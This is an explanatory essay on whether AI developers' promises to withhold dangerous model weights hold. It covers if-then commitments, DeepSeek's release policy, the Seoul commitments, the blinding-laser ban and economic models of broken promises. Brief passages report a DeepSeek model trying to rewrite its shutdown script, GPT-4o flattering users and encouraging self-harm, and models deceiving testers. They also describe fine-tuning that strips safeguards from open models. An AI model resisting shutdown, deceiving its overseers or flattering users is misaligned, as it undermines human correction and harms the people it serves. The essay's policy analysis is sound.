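# Do Promises to Withhold Dangerous AI Model Weights Hold When Tested?

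## What a conditional promise to withhold weights says

A weight-withholding commitment is an AI developer's promise not to publish a model's trained parameters if the model proves able to do certain dangerous things, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers usually place the promise inside a frontier safety framework (the name varies by company), which sets out their danger thresholds, their tests, the safeguards they will apply and who decides. Most of these promises date from a time when no model came near the thresholds, so developers could keep them without withholding anything. Models have since become far more capable, and releasing one can be worth a great deal to its developer. A promise is tested only when it would stop a developer from releasing a model it wants to release. What the developer must then do depends on the promise's wording, which varies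 widely.

### What publishing the weights gives away

A model's weights are the numbers, learned during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are the valuable part because training a large model takes enormous computing resources, while running or adjusting the finished one takes far less. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open-weight models from strictly open-source ones, because developers who publish weights often keep the training data and code private. This limits what outsiders can learn about how a model was made but hardly limits what they can do with it.

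The alternative is access through the developer's own servers, either on a website or through an API, which lets software query the model. The developer can then screen requests and answers, check who its customers are, close accounts, and patch or withdraw the model. It loses all of these controls over a model that users download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in recent tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

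Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, remains in effect when the weights are released, but users can remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can at most hope to make removal difficult. Removal is often easy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cite research in which as few as ten unrelated training examples broke leading methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Not every attacker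 needs the skill to remove safeguards, because one competent team can do it and publish the modified model for everyone else.

The most durable defence that Tse and colleagues identify is filtering hazardous material out of the training data. This makes it harder to teach the model that material later, though a user can still supply the missing information from outside.

Publishing weights also cannot be undone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, which the company could not roll back in this way. Licence terms are a weak substitute for that control. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations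 that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Much of the reason for settling the rule before the model exists is that a developer can later publish weights it withheld too cautiously but cannot recall weights it published too early.

Withholding weights also has drawbacks, because open weights let researchers inspect a model's internals, hospitals or firms run it without sending data elsewhere, and security teams adapt it to their own defences. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). The dispute is therefore about particular models, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers marginal risk as one way to judge them, meaning the risk that a release adds to what people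 can already do with existing models and other technology. If a comparable model is already available for download, the added risk of another may be small. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but Tse and colleagues caution that small additions can accumulate over a series of releases.

### The if-then form

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, described their general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. In Karnofsky's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor, step by step, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the primer's notes, the actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000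 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent.

Once a model reaches that capability threshold, the developer may deploy it only if a determined actor would reliably fail to extract such advice. The developer may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Until the developer can meet both requirements, it should not deploy the model or even keep it.

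Open release meets neither condition. A user with the weights can train the refusals away, so a determined actor would not reliably fail, and publication gives the weights to everyone, including terrorists. This follows without a separate clause about open models.

Karnofsky did not go that far. He grants in the primer that there is a case for an explicit rule against open release at the threshold, but calls its application to open models an open question. Some risks might justify tighter security and deployment rules for a closed model without justifying the loss of all the benefits of open weights. Tse and colleagues would set a lower threshold for open weights than for closed ones, because nobody controls access after release and the developer has to account for what a well-resourced attacker could make of the model. These considerations can both be right, since an ability is more dangerous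 once the weights are public, but withholding them gives up more benefits than tightening controls on a closed model does. People who agree on the if-then form can therefore still disagree about the threshold for releasing weights.

### The parts of the promise

It helps to take such a promise apart, because a developer can loosen one part and leave the rest untouched.

- Threshold: the level of dangerous ability that triggers the promise.
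- Test: the measurements that show whether a model has reached the threshold, and the people who run and interpret them.
- Consequence: what the developer must then do, which in a weight-withholding commitment is to leave the weights unpublished.
- Competitor clause: a provision that lets the developer lower its safeguards if rivals proceed without equivalent ones.
- Power to revise: who may change the terms, when, and with what notice.
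- Enforcement: who would discover a breach, and what it would cost the developer.

Deciding whether a model has crossed Karnofsky's threshold takes judgement, because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices the model and see whether they managed to build and release a weapon. Researchers can instead set volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in or, for much less money, ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these questions is easier than building and releasing a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably below the threshold, but someone has to judge whether a model that does well has crossed it.

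Karnofsky also proposed a competitor clause for early, voluntary commitments, under which a developer might stop adhering if another developer that does not adhere comes close to building more capable models. This addresses a real worry that careful companies would fall behind careless ones, but it also makes the promise depend on events outside the developer's control.

DeepSeek published a conditional promise of this kind on 3 December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model below the strongest open one can be released under standard procedures, while one that matches or passes it needs further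 analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed ones in any of the four areas, DeepSeek will publish its weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its "red lines", the outcomes it regards as unacceptable. DeepSeek tests models for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service. It approves hosting and publication separately, so it could withhold a model's weights and still sell access to it.

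DeepSeek's policy is unusually explicit about the consequence but softer on the threshold and enforcement. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and it has not committed to publishing the full safety-margin analyses for its top tier, as ChinaTechNews notes. An internal ethics committee of at least seven people decides on approval. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, its members come from management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and outside experts join when necessary. When a rival publishes a stronger open model, a DeepSeek model of unchanged ability can also drop into a lower tier and face fewer conditions. This works much like a competitor clause, except that nobody has to invoke it.

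### From GPT-2 to Seoul

Developers withheld weights before they made conditional promises to do so. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI presented GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, and declined to publish the full model for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It published a much smaller version that February and one with 345 million parameters in May, while sharing larger versions with selected partners. Under this approach, which OpenAI called staged release, people had time to study the model at each step before the next. OpenAI acknowledged that others could reproduce its work, and in May it gave this as one reason for releasing the 345-million-parameter version, an early form of the marginal-risk argument.

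OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after first announcing it. It reported that readers gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next smaller version, and that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, its partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI weighed these findings as they came in, without having specified in advance which capability would keep the weights private or which test would decide the matter. GPT-2 is therefore a precedent for withholding weights and for staged release, but not for keeping an if-then commitment.

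METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept of written thresholds in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. By METR's count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025.

The broadest joint promise is the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies agreed to on 21 May 2024 and the British and South Korean governments announced. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as four developers known for open weights: Meta, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.ai, now Z.AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated,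 assess whether its models had breached them, and explain what it would do if they had. The signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

Each company set its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. The signatories could change their approach if they made the change and their reasons public. They included no competitor clause and no penalty. They promised security controls only for "unreleased" weights, and the text contains no specific rule about publishing weights. The ban on deployment would cover publication if it counts as deployment, which is the natural reading, though the signatories did not state this. Those who favoured open release evidently saw no conflict. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle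 East* (2024), Meta's Nick Clegg promoted the open model Llama 3, and Najwa Aaraj described the Technology Innovation Institute as committed to open-sourcing its language models.

### Withholding, securing and pausing

A promise not to publish weights is different from a promise to protect them from theft or to stop developing a model. Of the twelve policies METR compared, eleven covered the security of weights, eight set conditions for halting development, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. None of METR's nine headings is for publication, so these counts cannot show how many companies have promised to withhold weights.

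The promises also differ in what a company must give up to keep them. A company that sells access to a model already wants to protect the weights, because they are its most valuable asset and could be stolen. Good security is therefore weak evidence that the company would give up a release. Pausing development puts a company at a disadvantage because rivals carry on, but it can resume whenever it likes. Liu reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 for safety reasons. This is evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a disadvantage for safety. But Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so its conduct is a poor guide to what a company would do if its standing depended on open release.

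These promises are still indirectly connected, because the same framework often contains them all and the same executives interpret and revise it. If a company rewrites its rule on pausing when the rule becomes inconvenient, that is some reason to expect it to do the same with its rule on publication. How strong a reason depends on what the company would have had to give up to follow each rule.

### Classifying what happened

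The history of any such promise, up to a given date, fits one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened | What follows for the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Never triggered | No model that the developer wanted to release reached the threshold | Almost nothing, since keeping it cost nothing |
| Triggered and kept | A model reached the threshold, and the developer withheld the weights until it had met its own conditions | Evidence that the promise holds, provided that the developer wanted the release |
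| Triggered and bent | A model reached the threshold on a fair reading, and the developer released it by reading the test or the terms loosely | Evidence that the wording left too much room |
| Terms changed before the trigger | The developer loosened the promise before any model had reached the old threshold | Evidence about the power to revise |

It is hardest to distinguish a promise that was never triggered from one that the developer bent, because in both cases the company announces that its model fell short of the threshold and publishes the weights. To tell them apart, outsiders need to know whether the company tried to fine-tune the model for harm as an attacker would, what it compared the results with, and how it treated a borderline score. If the company has not published those details, they may be unable to tell which happened.

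Changed terms need similar care, because a developer that learns its threshold was badly drawn should redraw it. Karnofsky described early work on these commitments as "experimenting and prototyping". The timing and direction of a change matter most. A revision that loosens the terms shortly before a valuable release, when the company already has test results, deserves more suspicion than one that tightens them or comes long before any model is close. The extreme case of bending would be an outright breach, in which a company concedes that a model crossed the threshold and publishes it anyway, but a company that can rewrite its own document has little reason to do this.

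## Why agreement may be easier before any model is dangerous

Supporters of conditional promises think developers should make them while no model is near the threshold. They argue that developers would be willing to sign at that stage, and that an early promise would be useful even if the developer later abandoned it.

### Agreeing without agreeing on the danger

People disagree widely about when AI will be able to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, or whether it ever will. Karnofsky argues in the Carnegie Endowment primer that they can still accept the same if-then commitment. Someone who thinks the ability is imminent expects the commitment to bring in important safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is very distant expects it to require little more than regular testing. Karnofsky thinks the same approach could help in the dispute over open models, where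 people could ask which abilities should rule out open release instead of arguing about whether it is good or bad.

This compromise will not satisfy everyone. Karnofsky accepts that testing can probably never rule out a dangerous ability completely, so people who think the risk is huge and imminent may find any threshold too lax. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh a new technology's risks and benefits in advance.

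The developers who do sign are relying on conflicting forecasts, some of which must be wrong. A sceptical developer signs because it doubts the dangerous ability will appear, so it expects to give up almost nothing. If the ability does appear, keeping the promise means a sacrifice the developer never expected, which gives it a strong motive to reinterpret the wording.

### Not knowing who will be first

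Developers may also find it easier to agree while nobody knows which of them will own the first dangerous model. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan coined the phrase "veil of uncertainty" in 1985 for situations like this, where people choose a rule before they know whom it will favour.

As an invented example, suppose two developers are equally likely to build the first dangerous model. If it is released, the one that builds it would gain 60 and the other would lose 100. Without a rule against release, each expects ½ × 60 − ½ × 100 = −20. With a rule that both obey, each expects 0, so both agree to it.

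| Whose position | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Either developer, before they know who is first | −20 on average | 0 |
| The leader, once it has the model | +60 | 0 |
| The other developer, once the leader has the model | −100 | 0 |

Once one developer has the model, it would lose 60 by keeping the rule, so it objects. Release would still leave the two developers worse off by 40 combined, but the leader now knows that the harm will fall on its rival. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was best for its author when announced is no longer best when it must be carried out. The example explains why agreement is easy, but gives no reason to expect it to last. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* presents an economic model of treaties between countries in which uncertainty about future domestic policy similarly both attracts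 countries to cooperation and creates the possibility that one of them will renege.

Even the first step depends on the payoffs and on how each developer rates its chance of being first. With these payoffs, a developer gains from the rule only if it puts that chance below 62.5%. If both are overconfident and put it at 70%, each expects to gain 12 from having no rule, and neither signs. At even odds, they gain from the rule only if the rival's loss exceeds the leader's gain of 60. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on the public, who are not party to the agreement, so the rival's loss could well be smaller than that.

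The uncertainty is also weaker for open weights than for AI in general. When the sixteen companies made their commitments in Seoul in 2024, none could be sure who would reach a dangerous threshold first, but they already knew which of them published weights. A rule against publication would require no change from Anthropic, while it could block a release central to Meta's or Mistral AI's strategy. The veil of uncertainty therefore helps to explain a general promise not to deploy dangerous models better than it explains a specific promise to withhold weights.

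### Before anyone depends on the release

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity onwards. They argue that banning a new weapon can be easier than banning an established one, because armed forces do not yet rely on it and no officials are defending it from within. A similar argument applies to companies. Before training a model, a developer has not yet spent the money, and it does not yet have customers waiting for the model or a team whose work depends on its release.

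Scharre and Lamberth also find that control is easier when fewer parties have to agree. In 2024, Karnofsky thought the next generation of the most capable models would probably come from a small number of developers, all of which had shown interest in if-then commitments. He also expected a given ability to become cheaper to produce, which would bring in more developers and make it less likely that all of them would adhere. In this respect, waiting makes agreement harder even if no existing developer changes its mind.

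But ignorance can also discourage agreement. Scharre and Lamberth point out that governments may refuse to give up a weapon whose military value they do not yet know, particularly if they think it could transform warfare. A developer that expects its next model to be very valuable has a similar reason to refuse, or to sign only if the promise leaves it a way out.

### Time to prepare, and a draft for legislators

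An early promise can be useful even if it does not bind anyone, because tests and safeguards take time to build. With a written threshold, the people designing tests know what they are trying to detect. A company that expects a model to cross the threshold in two years also knows roughly when its safeguards must be ready. Painter (2025), who directs policy at METR, presents such commitments in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* as a roadmap for keeping safety and security in step with what models can do. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as reporting that several of its teams, including security and red teaming (the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses), "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to meet its own requirements in time.

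Preparation matters especially for open weights, because their most durable safeguard is filtering the training data, which the developer has to do before training begins. Karnofsky notes that repeating a training run to remove more data would probably be very expensive. A developer that first considers the threshold when the model is ready for release has therefore missed the cheapest time to filter the data.

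The strongest argument for early promises is that a company that breaks its word still has the tests it built and the staff it hired. But this supports early planning more than promising. A company could make the same preparations without telling anyone, although a public threshold gives outsiders something to check and safety staff something to cite when they ask for money.

Legislators can also base laws on company practice. In September 2024 Karnofsky suggested that more institutions could publish voluntary commitments over the following year or two, while those that already had them learned which tests and safeguards were practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow, and legislators could then write rules based on what had worked, perhaps within about two years. He did not expect the voluntary stage to be enough, and the primer warns that such commitments should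 not be expected to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities". On this account, an early promise has to last only until a law replaces it, and the case for the promise weakens if the law is delayed.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before anyone used it in battle. The clearest modern case is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, an addition to a United Nations convention on inhumane conventional weapons. It bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Governments that join may not use these weapons or transfer them to anyone else.

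The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998, and the treaty record on vLex lists 109 parties. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) found that no signatory had violated it and that no state had ever used such a weapon in armed conflict.

Several things made blinding lasers easy to ban. Only a few governments wanted them, and by January 1995 the United States was the only one at the preparatory talks that opposed having any protocol, according to Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, an account by a Red Cross lawyer who took part. Armies also had substitutes. Crootof notes that temporarily dazzling an enemy with a laser can often do the same job, and the protocol still allowed lasers for aiming and measuring distance. When the Pentagon dropped its opposition that September, one of its officials said that blinding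 made people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it, according to Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

The United States did give something up, though it was a small loss for the American military. The army had just ordered the first twenty units of a laser system designed to disable enemy optical equipment, which could also permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. The order was worth $12 million, and the whole programme was expected to reach $250 million. The Pentagon announced that it was cancelling the programme on 12 October, the day before the conference adopted the protocol.

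Like a commitment to withhold weights, the protocol on blinding lasers does not ban production. A developer that makes such a commitment can still build the model and sell access to it. Ten governments wanted the protocol to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Fear of uncontrolled spread also motivated both the protocol and commitments to withhold weights. The Red Cross warned that blinding lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would soon reach terrorists and criminals. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum, recounts that this helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons than if everybody did.

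The differences are larger. Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", whereas a leading AI model may be its developer's most valuable product. Negotiators could define the banned laser by its purpose without restricting other lasers, but a model's dangerous knowledge of biology is mixed with knowledge that makes it useful to medical researchers. Only testing can show whether the model is dangerous enough to withhold.

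Governments also had a selfish reason to keep the ban, since their own soldiers could be blinded. Scharre and Lamberth conclude from the wider history that fear of retaliation in kind sustains restraint in war, and that a treaty's legal status makes little difference. A developer that publishes dangerous weights faces no comparable threat, because most possible victims have no model of their own to release.

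The timing of the laser ban doesn't fit well with the view that agreement is easier earlier. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. When it and Switzerland raised the matter at a Red Cross conference in 1986, Doswald-Beck recalls, most governments thought the weapons were science fiction and took little interest. Support became widespread only in the mid-1990s, after years of campaigning. The remaining indifference faded in 1995, when a Chinese company was advertising a blinding laser at an arms fair and the American system was about to enter production. At a 2022 meeting held by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, veterans of the negotiations also described early apathy, then momentum as industry came close to mass production. The best moment for agreement was late, when the danger had become believable but few armies had anything to lose. For AI, that moment might be very short, because a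 developer may learn that a model is dangerous only when it is finished and ready to sell.

### Thresholds written with little knowledge

The main objection to early agreement is that people who write thresholds before the danger exists know too little to write them well. The rules may turn out vague, or precise about the wrong thing. Scharre and Lamberth cite the Hague declarations of 1899, in which governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas but not the release of gas from canisters. Germany used that gap in the First World War. For new technologies, they advise writing rules around a weapon's intended purpose, since technical details are likely to change. That advice is hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model, whose developer seldom intends the dangerous use.

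Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, largely accepts the criticism, describing the companies' early frameworks as often relatively vague and thinly justified. OpenAI itself called its risk levels "speculative", and one of Google DeepMind's thresholds referred to automating attacks on organisations with "a limited security posture" without defining "limited".

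Karnofsky replies that the realistic alternative to a rough commitment is usually no commitment. He argues that a mature understanding of AI risk could take decades, and that there are no past accidents or dangerous models to study until the danger has arrived. Companies should therefore, he says, treat a framework like one of their products, releasing an early version, finding its flaws, and continuing to improve it. He advises critics to pay less attention to a framework's lack of rigour and more to how often the company revises it and whether the company eventually settles the open questions. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

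It answers the complaint about vagueness well, but it lets companies revise their thresholds. A company that can correct a badly drawn threshold can also raise a well-drawn one that has become inconvenient, and the number of revisions doesn't show which it has done. In the two-developer example, the agreement worked because both developers accepted the rule before they knew who would be first, and the agreement loses that advantage if the leader can rewrite the rule after finding out.

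The reply is also hard to reconcile with the hope that company practice will become law. Karnofsky acknowledges that a company can revise its policy any number of times, while each change to a statute means a new political fight. He suggests that legislators require broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies. This avoids writing an early mistake into law, but it lets the company that wants to release a model set the threshold, which is the part of the promise that matters most when a release is valuable.

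Some advocates of a pause in AI development apply the idea of if-then commitments to the past. They ask what conditions for stopping development people would have named in 2020. One plausible answer is that developers should stop if a model deceived people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done this, at least in tests, and the industry has continued development. These advocates conclude that developers should now act as if they had made that commitment in 2020, and pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are necessary.

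This is weak evidence of bad faith. Nobody signed such a commitment, and with hindsight it is easy to choose conditions that models have already met. People may also have learned something since 2020, for example that a model can deceive its testers in an experiment without being able to do much damage. The argument is stronger as a warning about revising thresholds. If people grow used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, each new version of a threshold will tend to be more permissive than the last, even when everyone revising it is sincere. That is a reason to write thresholds early and make them hard to loosen later.

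## Why a promise that cost little may not bind

A developer that sets its own threshold for withholding weights can also loosen it, and it has most reason to do so when a release is worth most. Sceptics of early promises start from this point, drawing on economics and political science that long predate today's AI. Their argument doesn't depend on bad faith, because a developer can make a promise sincerely and still prefer to publish the weights once the model is ready.

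### A plan that stops being best

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the standard account of time inconsistency. In one of its examples, a government wants a flood plain to stay empty and says it will not build dams or levees to protect anyone who moves there. If people believed this, they would stay away. But once houses are there, protecting them is the better choice, even for a government that cares only about the public good. People can foresee this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. A law against building on the plain would prevent this.

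The mathematics shows where the plan goes wrong. In simplified notation, let π be the government's later policy, x what people do beforehand because they expect that policy, and W the resulting welfare. A government that could bind itself in advance would choose the π that satisfies

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial \pi} + \frac{\partial W}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{dx}{d\pi} = 0$$

The second term is the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier behaviour. By the time the government acts, the houses have either been built or not, so that term drops out and the government solves ∂W/∂π = 0 instead. The two answers differ unless the second term was already zero. Nothing makes the government take account of how expectations of its decision shaped choices people have already made. Kydland and Prescott stress that this is not short-sightedness, since the problem arises even if the government weighs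 the whole future correctly.

A promise to withhold weights also brings much of its benefit before the model is ready. Lawmakers may put off regulation, researchers who worry about safety may join the company, and a rival may make a similar promise. Withholding the weights later will not bring these benefits again, though the developer still has to consider whether anyone will believe its next promise. If lawmakers, unlike the people on the flood plain, fail to foresee the reversal, the developer can benefit from both the promise and the release.

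### What the words reveal

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that bind nobody and that cannot be verified, but that may still change what the listener believes. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of an employer deciding whether to give a worker, Sally, a demanding job or an easier one. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays more, she claims high ability either way and the employer learns nothing.

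Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for statements of intention. A statement is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants people to believe it only when it is true, and "self-committing" if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. If a woman tells a friend which restaurant she is going to so that they can eat together, her statement passes both tests. A developer's promise not to publish dangerous weights may fail both. The developer wants lawmakers to believe the promise even if it secretly intends to publish the weights. And if rivals believe the promise and hold back their own models, publishing becomes more attractive because there is less competition.

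Farrell and Rabin conclude that such talk can still carry information when the speaker and listener want similar things, and they note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled how much information survives when interests only partly agree. In their model, an informed speaker reports a broad range rather than an exact value, and communication can be more informative the closer the two sides' preferences are.

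Outsiders may learn little from a developer's announcement that a model fell short of its threshold. As an invented example, suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and the developer always wants outsiders to believe the score is 10 points lower than it is. The developer can then credibly convey only whether the score is below or above 70. Outsiders will estimate 35 on average if it says "low" and 85 if it says "high". A developer with a score of exactly 70 wants them to believe 60, which is halfway between those estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either answer. If the developer instead wants them to believe the score is 25 points lower, the cut-off rises to 100 and "low" covers every model, so outsiders learn nothing from hearing it. The more a developer wants to release a model, the less outsiders can learn from its announcement, unless they can check the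 tests.

### Binding oneself

One remedy is for the developer to set up a penalty for breaking its word. Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that companies have a legal right to be sued. This right is useful to them because nobody would lend to a company that could not be held to its debts. As Schelling puts it, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A purely voluntary safety framework lacks this legal backing, so a developer that breaks it mainly risks its reputation.

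Schelling thought that staking one's reputation on a promise could be a powerful way to make it credible, but only if outsiders can see both the original promise and what happened afterwards. Vague wording also weakens the pledge. His example is the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which declared in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The declaration was hard to believe because the agency had not settled how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked later whether it had added or subtracted anything. A developer creates the same problem if it promises to judge marginal risk but chooses the models for comparison only after seeing its test results.

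A party can make a promise credible in other ways. A 2023 brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tying one's hands through public commitments from sunk costs, which a party accepts from the start. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not exploit a decisive advantage in AI. It adds "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make a promise difficult or impossible to break later.

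Foreclosure is hard to achieve with model weights, because a developer can publish them for as long as it has them. The promise therefore has to hold through every later change in the company's leadership and finances. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data comes closest to foreclosure, because it leaves the developer with a less dangerous model to publish. Filtering is also a sunk cost, since the developer would have to pay for more training to undo it.

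### A small model of the decision

In a simple model, let G be the developer's gain from publishing the weights, compared with its next-best option. Let h be the harm from publication that the developer itself bears, including lawsuits, lost customers and whatever its leaders would feel about having caused a disaster. Let c be what it would lose by breaking its word. The developer keeps the promise only if h + c is at least G.

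| Case | G | h | c | h + c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 5 | 1 | 10 | 11 | Kept |
| High stakes | 200 | 20 | 10 | 30 | Broken |

At low stakes, the promise stops the developer from publishing. Without it, c (the developer's loss from breaking its word) would be zero, and the developer would publish for a net gain of 4. At high stakes, the developer bears twenty times as much harm but still publishes, because its gain is forty times as large and c is no higher. The promise would hold only if c were at least 180.

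In general, the promise changes the decision only when G is greater than h but no greater than h + c. If G is lower, the developer would withhold the weights anyway, and if G is higher, it would publish them despite the promise. The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, so the high-stakes developer would still publish even if that did 1,000 in harm to the public. The exception is if a court or its own conscience made the developer bear some of that harm, which would raise h.

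A developer that withholds its weights can often still sell access to the model, and this next-best option lowers G. If the high-stakes developer could earn 180 of its 200 that way, G would be 20 and the developer would keep its promise. A company whose strategy depends on other people building on its free models can't replace that benefit by selling access.

The model also shows why an early promise may reveal little about who made it. Suppose that making the promise is worth 1 to a developer in goodwill. A careless developer with the high-stakes figures knows that it would break the promise and lose 10 if a model crossed the threshold. If it thinks the chance of that is 1%, its expected loss is only 0.1, so it promises. A careful developer whose leaders dread the harm, with an h of 250, would withhold the weights anyway. It loses nothing by promising, so it promises too, and the promise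 doesn't help an outsider tell the two apart.

If the chance of crossing the threshold were 50%, the careless developer would expect to lose 5 by promising and gain only 1 in goodwill. It would stay silent, so a promise would identify the careful developer. With these figures, the careless developer breaks even at a 10% chance. Below that, both kinds of developer sign because neither expects to lose much by promising, whereas both sides in the earlier two-developer example signed because neither knew which would lead. Agreement is then easy, but a signature doesn't show whether a developer is careful.

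So far the developer could only keep the promise or openly break it, but it can also reinterpret it. Reinterpretation usually carries a smaller penalty than an open breach, because the developer can deny having broken anything. Suppose that penalty is 3. At low stakes, the net gain of 4 from publishing is less than the penalty of 10 for an open breach but more than the 3 for reinterpretation. The developer therefore reinterprets the promise it kept in the table. At high stakes it also chooses reinterpretation over an open breach, because the penalty is smaller.

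Bending a promise should therefore be much more common than openly breaking it. An open breach makes sense only where the wording leaves no room to argue that the promise was kept. Schelling described the same behaviour in negotiators, who need an excuse when they retreat, preferably "a rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment" that the other side finds persuasive. A developer may also be able to change the terms beforehand, though how much this hurts the developer depends on who notices.

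The figures are only illustrative. A company's safety staff and investors may disagree about both G and h, and the promise may affect whose view prevails.

### A clean record can mean an easy promise

Developers might answer that they have kept their promises so far. Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. One group found that governments generally complied with international agreements despite little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement mattered little and that most breaches came from unclear wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances.

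Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching did any damage. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides rehearsals are unnecessary. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating agreements they expect to break.

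To correct for this, Downs and colleagues consider a treaty's "depth of cooperation", which is how far it requires governments to depart from what they would otherwise have done. They find that many well-kept agreements were shallow. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Most cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before governments had ratified the Montreal Protocol. By contrast, the ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was repeatedly violated. Japan built one battleship 95% heavier than it had announced.

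Their theory matches the condition in the small model. A punishment has to hurt the violator at least as much as the violation benefits it, so deeper agreements need heavier punishments. In their example of two countries cutting tariffs, a 5% cut needs a punishment lasting only two periods, but even a permanent punishment could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Compliance can improve when a breach is visible and expensive, as it did with oil pollution rules for tankers. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limits many times over. Regulators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. A ship without the right certificate risked detention, which cost about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

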